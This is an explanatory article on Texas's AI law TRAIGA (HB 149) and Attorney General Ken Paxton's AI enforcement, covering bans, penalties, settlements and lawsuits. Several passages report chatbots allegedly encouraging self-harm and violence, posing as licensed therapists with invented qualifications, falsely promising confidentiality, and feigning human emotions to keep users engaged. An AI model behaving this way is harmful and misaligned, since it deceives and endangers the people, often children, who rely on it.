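# Ken Paxton and the enforcement of Texas's AI law (TRAIGA, HB 149)

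## What does TRAIGA forbid, and what power does it give the attorney general?

Ken Paxton, a Republican, has been attorney general of Texas since January 2015. The attorney general is elected and runs the state agency that brings civil cases in the name of Texas. According to its website, the office helps consumers by taking complaints, filing civil cases in the public interest and teaching people to spot scams. Since 1 January 2026, it has also been responsible for enforcing the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which passed as House Bill 149 (HB 149).

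Several Texas laws already applied to AI companies before TRAIGA. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) is the state's general law against false, misleading or deceptive business conduct, and the attorney general's office used it in its 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a health-care AI firm. The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), which the office lists among the privacy laws it enforces, covers minors' data and parental controls. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) gives residents rights over the personal data that companies hold about them. The biometric identifier law, section 503.001 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, requires a business to give notice and get consent before it captures a fingerprint, a voiceprint or the geometry of a face. Paxton's main AI lawsuit, filed against OpenAI in October 2026, reportedly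 rests on older laws like these rather than on TRAIGA, perhaps partly because of how TRAIGA is worded.

### From HB 1709 to HB 149

The law began as a much broader bill. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, introduced HB 1709, the first version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, just before Christmas 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that it would put heavy compliance obligations on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI. High-risk meant any system that was a substantial factor in a decision about, for example, someone's job, housing, insurance, medical care or parole. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and give customers a written report on each system's limits and risks. Companies using the systems would have had to write an impact assessment every year. Consumers could have appealed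 a decision that harmed them and demanded an explanation.

The tech industry and free-market groups pushed back aggressively, according to the advocacy group TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), and on 14 March 2025 Capriglione refiled the bill as HB 149 under the same title. The new version dropped the high-risk category, the reports and the annual assessments. It doubled the time a company had to fix a violation before the state could sue, from 30 days to 60. It also cut the fine for breaking one of the bans and failing to fix the violation in time, from at least $80,000 to at most $12,000.

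In *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Capriglione said the cure period gives a business enough time to repair the violation, and "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties". He said the aim was to protect people from some of the biggest harms without being overburdensome. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told IAPP that the sponsors may also have trimmed the bill to placate members of Congress, who were then considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Capriglione said most of the work came before the moratorium proposal.

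The legislature also cut two bans from HB 149. As filed, the bill barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices as the DTPA defines them, and it barred discrimination by political viewpoint, including the use of AI to remove or demote users for political speech. TCJL's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*, a summary by a Texas group that follows civil-liability bills, shows that both bans survived the House committee. The Senate committee's version, which the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) described on 20 May, contained neither, and replaced the political ban with a narrower one on systems built to impair constitutional rights. Without the deception ban, the attorney general's office has to bring its case under the DTPA itself if it thinks an AI company has misled its customers.

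The House passed its version 146 to 3 on 23 April 2025. The Senate passed the amended bill 31 to 0 on 23 May, and the House accepted the changes 121 to 17 a week later. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June.

### The bans and the disclosure duty

The final text of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* defines an AI system broadly enough to cover most software that makes predictions, recommendations or content from inputs. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. A "developer" is someone who develops a system provided in Texas, whether for sale or free, and a "deployer" is someone who deploys one for use there. TRAIGA drops the exemption for small businesses that was in HB 1709.

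TRAIGA has only a few bans that apply to everyone, including private companies. Each has its own wording on intent, which largely determines what conduct it forbids.

| Section | Banned conduct | Wording on intent |
|---|---|---|
| 552.052 | Developing or deploying a system to push someone toward self-harm, violence or crime | "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" |
| 552.055 | Developing or deploying a system to impair a person's rights under the US Constitution | "with the sole intent" |
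| 552.056 | Developing or deploying a system to discriminate illegally by race, sex, age, religion, disability or another protected trait | "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| 552.057(1) | Developing or distributing a system to make or spread child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes | "with the sole intent" |
| 552.057(2) | Developing or distributing a system that holds sexual text conversations while posing as a child | "intentionally develop or distribute" |

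The "sole intent" requirement is hard to meet. A general image generator that will produce an illegal deepfake when a user asks for one has many other purposes, so its developer could hardly have had that sole intent. The ban fits an app built only to make such deepfakes. HB 1709 would have been much broader, covering any system "capable of producing" such images. The ban on sexual chat in a child's persona was also narrowed. The Senate committee's version covered systems capable of such conversations, while the enacted version covers systems that engage in them.

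The discrimination ban does not apply to insurers providing insurance services if insurance law on unfair discrimination already covers them. A federally insured bank automatically complies with the ban if it complies with all banking laws.

State and local government bodies face two more bans. They may not use AI to give people a social score that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the basis for the score, or that infringes a legal right. They also may not use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without that person's consent, if the gathering would infringe the person's rights. The law's definition of a governmental entity excludes hospital districts and public universities.

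TRAIGA's one disclosure duty applies to government agencies and health-care providers. An agency must tell members of the public who interact with its AI system, clearly and in plain language, that they are dealing with AI, even where this would be obvious. A provider that uses AI in a service or treatment must tell the patient by the day the service or treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. An ordinary business whose customers chat with a bot has no such duty under TRAIGA.

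Section 552.054(c), at the end of TRAIGA's section on government use of biometrics, makes any violation of the state's biometric identifier law a violation of TRAIGA too. The biometric law binds private businesses, so a company that captures faceprints without consent can violate both statutes, and the attorney general does not have to prove intent to discriminate or harm. The older law already gives the attorney general exclusive enforcement authority and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the office's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*.

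TRAIGA also loosened that older law. The notice-and-consent rule no longer covers biometric data that a company uses to train or offer an AI system, unless the system is used to identify specific individuals. It also no longer covers AI built for security or to fight fraud. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* predicts that the training exception will help companies that build large models. But TRAIGA also tightened the rule on consent, so a photo being online no longer counts as consent from the person in it, unless that person put it there.

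### From complaint to lawsuit

Enforcement starts with a complaint from the public. Section 552.102 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* requires the attorney general's office to run a web page where consumers can report violations. After receiving a complaint there, the office may issue a civil investigative demand (CID), a legally binding demand for information that can come before any lawsuit.

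TRAIGA is unusual in requiring a complaint before the office can send a civil investigative demand. HB 1709 would have let the office act whenever it had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The DTPA's equivalent power, reprinted in Justia's *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), requires only a belief that someone may hold documents relevant to an investigation. Under TRAIGA, a news story about a dangerous chatbot does not entitle the office to send a demand. The requirement is probably easy to meet in practice, because one complaint is enough and section 552.103 sets no standard of evidence for it. The Texas Attorney General reported receiving over 2,000 complaints in a year through the privacy portal opened in July 2024, so the office should not have to wait long for one about AI.

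TRAIGA requires the attorney general to set up a web page for AI complaints, in a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026). The legislature gave the office until 1 September 2026 to post it, eight months after the bans took effect. The page was uncertain at first, because another clause excuses state agencies from duties under the Act in any year when the legislature has not specifically funded them, and HB 149 appropriated nothing. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (McGinty, 2025) gives the office's own estimate of its needs: twelve more staff, $4 million a year for outside AI experts, and about $4.1 million in one-time technology costs, including the complaint system. In June 2026, *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*, on a development copy of the attorney general's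 website, directed complaints about AI systems to the existing privacy form.

With a CID the office may ask for eight kinds of information:

- the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits
- the type of data used to program or train it
- the categories of data it takes in
- its outputs
- the metrics the company uses to judge its performance
- its known limitations
- monitoring and user safeguards after release
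- any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation

Most of the descriptions need only be "high-level". The list closely tracks the annual impact assessment in HB 1709. That bill would have required the assessment from every company with a high-risk system, while under TRAIGA the attorney general can request the information from a company that somebody has complained about. A company that has not already documented it will have to prepare its answers under a deadline.

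The procedure comes from section 15.10 of the same code, which the Texas Legislature added in 1983 for antitrust investigations. A company that receives a demand has 20 days, or until the demand is due if that is sooner, to ask a court to change the demand or set it aside. The judge must presume that the attorney general acted in good faith and within the office's authority unless there is evidence otherwise. Meanwhile, the company must comply with any part it has not challenged. If it refuses, the office can seek a court order, and defying a final order is contempt. Destroying or falsifying documents to evade a demand is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. The material a company hands over is generally confidential, but the office may use it in its investigation and in court, and may share it with other Texas or federal law enforcement officials for civil purposes.

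If the attorney general's office concludes that someone has violated TRAIGA, it must send written notice naming the specific provisions and wait 60 days before suing. It cannot sue if, in that time, the recipient cures the violation and sends a written statement saying so, with supporting documents and any changes to internal policy needed to prevent a repeat. If it does sue, the office can ask for penalties, a court order against further violations, and its legal and investigative costs.

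Section 552.104 bars "an action against the person" who has cured a violation, without adding "under this chapter". A company might argue that a cure also protects it from a DTPA suit over the same conduct. The argument looks weak, since the rest of the section is about violations of TRAIGA, but some defence lawyer will very likely try it.

The attorney general has "exclusive" authority to enforce TRAIGA, with one exception. A state agency that licenses someone, such as a medical board, may suspend or revoke the licence of a person found in violation and impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after the attorney general has won the case and recommended further action. Private individuals cannot sue under TRAIGA, and no regulator writes binding rules on what the bans mean. HB 1709 would have given that job to a new AI council, but the council that TRAIGA created may issue only reports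 and non-binding guidance. The attorney general therefore decides first what the law covers, and a judge reviews that interpretation only if someone accused of a violation contests it.

### What a violation costs

The penalties come in three bands:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court finds curable, or for breaking a promise made in a cure statement
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court finds uncurable
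- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

Under the enacted text, the penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 applies only if a court finds that the violation could not be cured. IAPP's report instead describes it as applying to any violation that a company leaves uncured for 60 days. TRAIGA does not define what makes a violation incurable. A company could presumably cure a violation involving a discriminatory hiring tool by withdrawing the tool and reconsidering the people it rejected, but it could not cure a violation that led to a suicide.

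Suppose a company ignores a notice about one curable violation, and the court counts 30 days of continued violation. If the penalty for the violation and the daily penalty are added together, as the word "and" between them suggests, the company would owe between $70,000 and $1,212,000. Nearly all of that range comes from the daily penalty, which a judge can set between $2,000 and $40,000. TRAIGA gives no guidance on how to choose the amount.

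The other large unknown is how to count violations. Capriglione told IAPP that penalties apply per violation, and said an insurer whose AI wrongly refuses home insurance to 5,000 people could be liable for each refusal. The insurer would then owe at least $50 million, and up to $1 billion if the refusals were uncurable. But the example fits the enacted text badly, because insurers already subject to insurance discrimination law are exempt from the discrimination ban, and a wrongful refusal is not a violation without intent. Arguably, refusals shouldn't be counted at all, because the ban is on developing or deploying a system with a forbidden aim, and a company might do that once and affect thousands of people.

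### Defences and the sandbox

A defendant is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. This may be the Act's most valuable provision for developers of general-purpose AI, because much of the harm people worry about starts with a user's request.

A defendant is also not liable if it discovers the violation itself through feedback, through testing (including "red-teaming", where testers attack a system to find its flaws), or by following state agency guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The clause is badly punctuated, but read literally, it does not make following the NIST profile a complete defence by itself.

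HB 149 as filed gave this defence to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, but the final text requires only that the company discover it. Read literally, the final text would protect a company that found through its own testing that it was breaking the law and kept doing so. I don't expect a court to accept that reading, but the text no longer rules it out.

The attorney general's office cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. That limit applies only to penalties, so the office could still ask a judge to stop a developer from finishing a system built for a banned purpose. A defendant that believes in good faith it has done nothing wrong can ask for an expedited hearing.

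TRAIGA also sets up a "sandbox" that lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months, or longer with an extension, without the licences they would otherwise need. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it and requires quarterly reports. The attorney general may not pursue a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived for the test, but the state cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans and disclosure duties. A company testing a medical chatbot might be exempt from some licensing rules but still face a lawsuit if it built the chatbot to encourage self-harm. IAPP therefore overstated the protection when it described the sandbox as letting companies test "without fear of violating the law".

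### Broad construction, intent and reasonable care

Section 551.003 requires that TRAIGA "be broadly construed" to serve its purposes, which include protecting people from known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Brown pointed to that phrase, and to the office's record of bringing AI cases, as reasons for companies not to feel too safe. But under section 552.056, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. It is unclear how far broad construction can extend the law given that limit.

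If a hiring tool rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, an employer that doesn't know this has not violated the law, however foreseeable the problem was. An employer that chose the tool to keep older people out has violated it, and the rejection rates help prove intent. The case is harder when an employer's own audit revealed the pattern and it kept the tool because it was cheap. The phrase "by itself" leaves room for the attorney general's office to present the statistics alongside the audit and ask a court to infer intent. Broad construction might help the office there, but it cannot remove the intent requirement, which the legislature wrote expressly into the ban. Section 552.002 also weighs against a broad reading, because it bars construing the chapter to impose a requirement that adversely affects anyone's rights, including free speech. A chatbot company accused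 of encouraging self-harm would surely cite that section.

The other puzzle is a sentence in section 552.105 that creates a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". Nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The sentence made sense in HB 1709, which gave developers and deployers a duty of care and granted them the presumption if they did the required paperwork. HB 149 as filed still granted it only if they met their duties to prevent violations. The final text gives it to everyone unconditionally. The sentence is probably left over from the earlier bill.

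The presumption of reasonable care adds little where a ban requires intent, because proof that a company set out to encourage suicide also proves it was not being careful. The presumption could matter more for the parts of TRAIGA that don't require intent, which are the disclosure duty and the biometric violations that section 552.054(c) brings in. A clinic that forgot to tell patients about its AI could argue that the state must first show that the clinic was careless. On a biometric claim, the attorney general could avoid both that argument and the 60-day wait by suing only under the biometric identifier law.

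## What had Paxton's office done about AI before the law took effect?

On 4 June 2024, about a year before TRAIGA became law, Paxton announced a new team in his office's Consumer Protection Division to enforce the state's privacy laws, including the biometric identifier law. George and Newman (2025), in *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy*, counted more than ten lawyers on the team and expected it to grow. According to State AG Report's *Texas AG Gearing Up for "Aggressive" Enforcement*, the legislature had given the office millions of dollars to enforce the TDPSA, which was about to take effect. The plan included AI from the start. In a statement quoted in The Texas Tribune (2024), Paxton listed companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" among the risks to Texans that the office took seriously.

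Most of the team's work did not lead to lawsuits. In July 2025 the Texas Attorney General reported that the team had investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies in a year and sent dozens of notices of TDPSA violations. Like TRAIGA, the TDPSA gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can sue. George and Newman write that the office began talks with numerous companies about fixing violations within two months of the TDPSA taking effect. The office did not file its first TDPSA lawsuit, against the insurer Allstate over drivers' data, until January 2025. If it handles TRAIGA in the same way, the public will hear about few of the violations it finds.

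### The Meta and Google settlements

Two settlements show how much money the biometric identifier law can bring in. In 2011 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which used facial recognition to propose names for the people in a user's photos. The feature recorded the geometry of their faces, and Facebook turned it on by default for every Texan. Texas sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in February 2022, alleging that it had never obtained the consent the biometric law requires and that it had also violated the DTPA. This was the state's first suit under the biometric law, which dated from 2009. Meta denied wrongdoing and fought the case until July 2024, when it agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. The Texas Attorney General called this the largest settlement ever obtained in a case brought by a single state.

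Because Meta settled, no court decided whether Tag Suggestions was illegal. The size of the possible penalties helps explain why Meta paid. At the maximum of $25,000 per violation, 56,000 violations would add up to $1.4 billion, and Texas alleged that Meta had captured the biometric data of millions of people. TRAIGA's exception for AI training probably wouldn't have helped Meta, because the purpose of Tag Suggestions was to identify specific individuals.

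Texas sued Google in October 2022, alleging that several of its products collected face geometry and voiceprints without consent, even from people who didn't use Google. Google settled in May 2025 for $1.375 billion. The settlement resolved several lawsuits, including claims about location data, so only part of the money was for biometrics. In January 2025, a state appeals court had dismissed another Texas suit against Google for lack of jurisdiction. That suit was about how fully the company disclosed its data collection.

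Neither settlement is much evidence of the 2024 team's work, because Texas had filed both biometric lawsuits in 2022 and worked with two private law firms on the Meta case. On the day Paxton announced the team, The Texas Tribune was already reporting that Meta might settle within weeks. For AI companies, the settlements matter mainly because they show what the office can obtain under a law that doesn't require it to prove intent to harm.

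### Pieces Technologies and DeepSeek

The office's first settlement over generative AI was with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software to hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, and its software gave hospital staff summaries of each patient's condition and treatment. It could also draft clinical notes. A hallucination, a false statement that an AI system makes up, could mislead a doctor who relied on a summary.

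Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. The two figures are equal, and they mean little unless the buyer knows what Pieces was counting. If it counted errors per sentence, and a typical summary had 20 sentences, about one summary in 5,000 would contain a severe error. A rate of one error per 100,000 summaries would be 20 times lower.

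Either rate would take a lot of checking to establish. A company would need to review a random sample of about 300,000, and find no severe errors, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. When the office announced the settlement, it did not explain how Pieces had calculated its rate or give its own estimate of the true rate.

The office argued that Pieces had misled hospitals about accuracy, which the DTPA forbids. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) states outright that Pieces "made deceptive claims", but then says only that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". George and Newman saw no specific allegations in the case, only a suggestion that the hallucination rate may have been deceptive. They class the case as "AI washing", or making misleading claims about what an AI product can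 do.

Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that its published rate was accurate. Legal Newsline reported that Pieces also accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement. The office had announced a settlement of claims about both accuracy and safety, while Pieces said the agreement focused only on the hallucination rate. Outsiders can't tell who was right about the rate, because the case ended before anyone tested it in public.

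The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise that the DTPA allows the office to accept instead of suing. A company that makes this promise doesn't admit a violation, but if it later breaks the promise, the breach counts as evidence of a DTPA violation, which it must then rebut. A Dallas County court entered an agreed order on 2 October 2024, two weeks after the announcement, without finding that Pieces had broken the law. Pieces said the settlement was not financial. The terms last five years, although Pieces said the office could release the company after one year on request.

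Under the settlement, Pieces must define any performance metric it advertises for its generative AI and explain how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its claims in line with the auditor's findings. It must also give its customers documentation about its products. Most of this matches the information that TRAIGA now lets the office demand from a company:

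| What Pieces must disclose | What the office can demand under TRAIGA |
|---|---|
| The meaning of each advertised metric and how Pieces calculated it | The metrics the company uses to judge performance |
| The type of data or models used in training | The type of data used to program or train the system |
| Intended purpose and use, with any training that users need | Purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits |
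| Known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients | Known limitations |
| Known or reasonably knowable misuses that could cause errors or harm | No separate item, though user safeguards may cover some of this |
| Whatever else users need to understand outputs, watch for patterns of error and avoid misuse | Outputs, monitoring and user safeguards, and other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation |
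| No separate item | Categories of data the system takes in |

TRAIGA's list also follows the impact assessment in HB 1709, so the overlap doesn't prove that the legislature copied the settlement. The settlement does more for hospitals than TRAIGA because Pieces has to inform its customers, including about limitations it should have discovered. A company answering a demand under TRAIGA informs only the attorney general's office, usually in confidence. If Pieces made the same advertising claim today, the office would still need the DTPA to challenge it.

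The office suspected AI washing again in February 2025, when it announced an investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It also raised security concerns and told DeepSeek that it had violated the TDPSA. A month later, George and Newman knew of no lawsuit. In July 2025, the office still listed protecting Texans from a Chinese AI company "that was violating Texas privacy law", presumably DeepSeek, among its achievements. It cited no court ruling to support this conclusion.

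### Chatbots, children and therapy

On 12 December 2024, Paxton announced investigations of Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. Character.AI lets users create and publish chatbot characters for others to talk to. Three days earlier, two Texas families had sued the company and its backer Google in federal court in the Eastern District of Texas, according to the Center for Humane Technology (2024), which was advising on the case. Futurism reported that the families alleged the company's chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused their children and encouraged self-harm and violence. Smalley reported in *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies* that one of the chatbots had suggested that a teenager kill his parents.

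The timing suggests that the families' lawsuit prompted the investigations, but the office didn't mention it. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram, Discord* (2024) linked them to an October lawsuit against TikTok. The legal theory was about data and parental controls and didn't directly address what the chatbots had told children. The SCOPE Act forbids digital services from sharing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission, and requires tools that let parents manage a child's privacy settings. The TDPSA has notice and consent rules for minors' data. The office asserted that both laws "extend to how minors interact with AI products".

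Whether the SCOPE Act covers Character.AI is open to argument. George and Newman summarise the law as covering services that let users socialise with other users, create a profile and post content that others can see. Character.AI's published characters fit part of that description. But a child talking alone to a chatbot isn't socialising with another user, and the company could argue that the law was written for social networks.

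In August 2024, a federal judge blocked the law's rules on monitoring and filtering harmful content, finding that they restricted speech unconstitutionally. In February 2025, the same court blocked its limits on targeted advertising and some of its content monitoring and age verification rules. The office appealed both preliminary orders. The orders left in place the rules on data sharing and parental tools that the office had cited against Character.AI, but blocked the rules closest to the families' complaints.

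The office announced no civil investigative demands in December 2024. Character.AI told Futurism that it welcomed working with regulators, and on the day of the announcement it promised parental controls and a separate AI model for teenagers. The investigation has no publicly known outcome for Character.AI. The Texas Attorney General later expanded a SCOPE Act investigation of Discord, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Paxton sued the company in May 2026.

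Paxton opened a second investigation of Character.AI on 18 August 2025, along with one of Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making chatbots. This time his office was investigating deception, which the DTPA prohibits. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. The office also objected that chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms allowed conversations to be logged and used for advertising and product development. It sent the companies civil investigative demands.

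The office did not name a specific incident that prompted the investigation. Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims* notes that the news site 404 Media had reported in April that chatbots from both companies claimed to be licensed professionals. Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Meta said it labels its AIs, adds a disclaimer that responses come from AI and directs users to professionals when appropriate.

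The main difficulty in the case, as Character.AI's reply suggests, is that users create the characters. The company could therefore argue that it made no claim when a "Psychologist" character invented a licence. The office could answer that the company's own model produced the words, and that a distressed child may believe the character rather than the disclaimer.

The complaint about privacy looks stronger, because both companies' privacy policies describe collecting data from conversations. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist in tests by consumer groups and promised that anything shared "stays just between you and me". If a company keeps and uses the conversation, that promise is false no matter who created the character, but a court would still have to decide whether to hold the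 company responsible for the promise.

The August investigation doesn't appear to have led to a Texas lawsuit or settlement with either company over therapy chatbots. Kentucky became the first state to bring a chatbot harm case when it sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). By then, Texas had been investigating the company for almost 13 months.

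### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. On 12 October 2026 its parent, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision.

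Character.AI planned to auction its platform along with its users' conversations. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included IP addresses, location-related metadata and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The opening bid was $10 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. The proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use the data.

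Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and chats users had written as minors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names all 41, and Texas is not among them.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won a separate bid of $20 million for certain assets, including a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

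Character.AI also said it would not transfer the accounts of under-18 users, or their data, to Smirks and Pangs. That would answer much of the states' objection, but perhaps not all of it, because a 19-year-old's account may hold conversations from when the user was 16, and a child who gave a false age may be registered as an adult. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

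Texas's absence from the coalition is surprising because the SCOPE Act forbids selling a minor's data without a parent's permission, and the office cited that rule when it first investigated Character.AI. Texas may still be pursuing the matter, since the office often acts alone, as it did against Meta and Google, and an investigation can continue without any public filing. News coverage through early December shows no separate Texas objection, although one could be on the court's docket unreported.

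Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law generally lets a state keep enforcing its consumer protection laws. So Paxton's office could still sue Character Technologies over its past conduct. Collecting a penalty would be harder, because Texas would probably have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds of the sale.

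## How has the office acted since the law took effect?

Eleven months after TRAIGA took effect, the attorney general's office has not publicly used it against anyone. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, found no lawsuits or penalties in the first six months. By then the AI council had issued no guidance, and the state had announced no sandbox participants. News coverage through early December 2026 shows no TRAIGA lawsuit, settlement or penalty since, and no notice of violation or civil investigative demand under the Act.

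The office moved faster with the TDPSA, filing its first lawsuit about six months after that law took effect. But lawsuits are a poor measure of enforcement under TRAIGA, which gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after they receive a notice. Companies that fix the problem in time have no reason to announce the notice, and the law doesn't require the office to publish it. The office may have sent notices that will never become public, or none at all.

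Complaint numbers would be a better clue, because every TRAIGA demand has to start with a complaint. The deadline for the AI complaint page passed on 1 September, but news coverage gives no count of complaints received.

Meanwhile, the office has been enforcing older laws. Over a few days in May 2026, Paxton sued Netflix, Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp under the DTPA, sued Discord, and began investigating Meta's AI smart glasses. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) calls this a campaign of "regulation through enforcement". Attorneys general elsewhere are using older laws too, applying consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026).

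The glasses could plausibly lead to a first TRAIGA claim. If Meta used them to recognise strangers' faces without consent, it could violate the biometric identifier law, and therefore TRAIGA, even if it meant no harm.

### The OpenAI lawsuit

On 23 October 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in district court in Collin County. The 67-page petition names six OpenAI entities, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act.

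In its DTPA count, Texas alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and failed to warn users of its dangers. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave children unsuitable content without adequate age checks, and falsely presented itself as having human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

Texas cites three cases that were already the subject of other lawsuits. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. A Florida State University student asked ChatGPT questions before a 2025 shooting at the university that killed two people and injured six. In Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a person who had talked extensively with ChatGPT killed nine people.

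Even if a court accepts all three accounts, Texas must still connect them to deception. The Nelson case fits best, because a confident but wrong answer about drug safety bears directly on whether OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's reliability. The shootings fit less easily, because Texas would have to show that OpenAI misled people about what its safeguards would stop or hid a danger it should have disclosed.

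In its SCOPE Act count, Texas alleges that free ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age but doesn't verify it. It also alleges that OpenAI doesn't verify that someone claiming to be a child's parent really is, and doesn't give verified parents the tools the act requires, such as a way to limit the sale of a child's data.

This count has some weak points. Like Character.AI, OpenAI could argue that the SCOPE Act doesn't cover a chatbot that most people use alone. Texas could point to features for sharing conversations, but a court might find them too minor to bring the whole product under the law. The Act also generally requires a service only to have users register their age when they open an account, not to verify it. The claim about parents looks stronger if the Act applies, because the Act expressly requires a service to verify a parent's identity and relationship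 to the child.

Besides money, Paxton is seeking an injunction that would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. OpenAI also couldn't release any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safeguards and approved the release. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants an order to stop ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence.

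The Texas legislature never enacted anything like the evaluator requirement that Paxton wants a judge to impose on OpenAI. Lawmakers dropped HB 1709's weaker requirement that companies write their own annual impact assessments, and TRAIGA lets a company release a model without anyone's approval. A judge can order a company that broke the law to do more than the law requires of others, but OpenAI will surely argue that stopping deceptive advertising doesn't require court approval of each new model.

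Texas also wants up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, the profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and legal fees. It put its claim at over $1 million, but that is the top bracket in Texas's pleading rules, so it gives little indication of how much the state hopes to win.

Suing Altman personally is unusual, according to Smalley, though it has some basis in Texas law. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Miller v. Keyser* (2002) that a company's agent can be personally liable under the DTPA for misrepresentations the agent made while doing the job. Texas therefore needs to show that Altman himself made misleading statements. The petition opens with a 2015 quotation in which Altman predicts that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". That may help to show that he knew of dangers, but it's an odd choice for showing that he misled people, because it doesn't promise safety.

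OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards. The company also said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company". News coverage through early December shows no ruling on Texas's claims or on the injunction.

### The same facts under TRAIGA

The closest TRAIGA ban is section 552.052, on systems that push people toward self-harm, violence or crime. The DTPA would be easier for the office to use in almost every respect:

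| | TRAIGA, section 552.052 | DTPA |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | OpenAI developed or deployed ChatGPT in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage self-harm, violence or crime | A false, misleading or deceptive act in trade, with knowledge or intent needed only for some types of claim |
| Conduct covered | From 1 January 2026 | Earlier conduct too |
| Warning before a lawsuit | Written notice and a 60-day wait | Contact at least seven days ahead, except in certain urgent cases |
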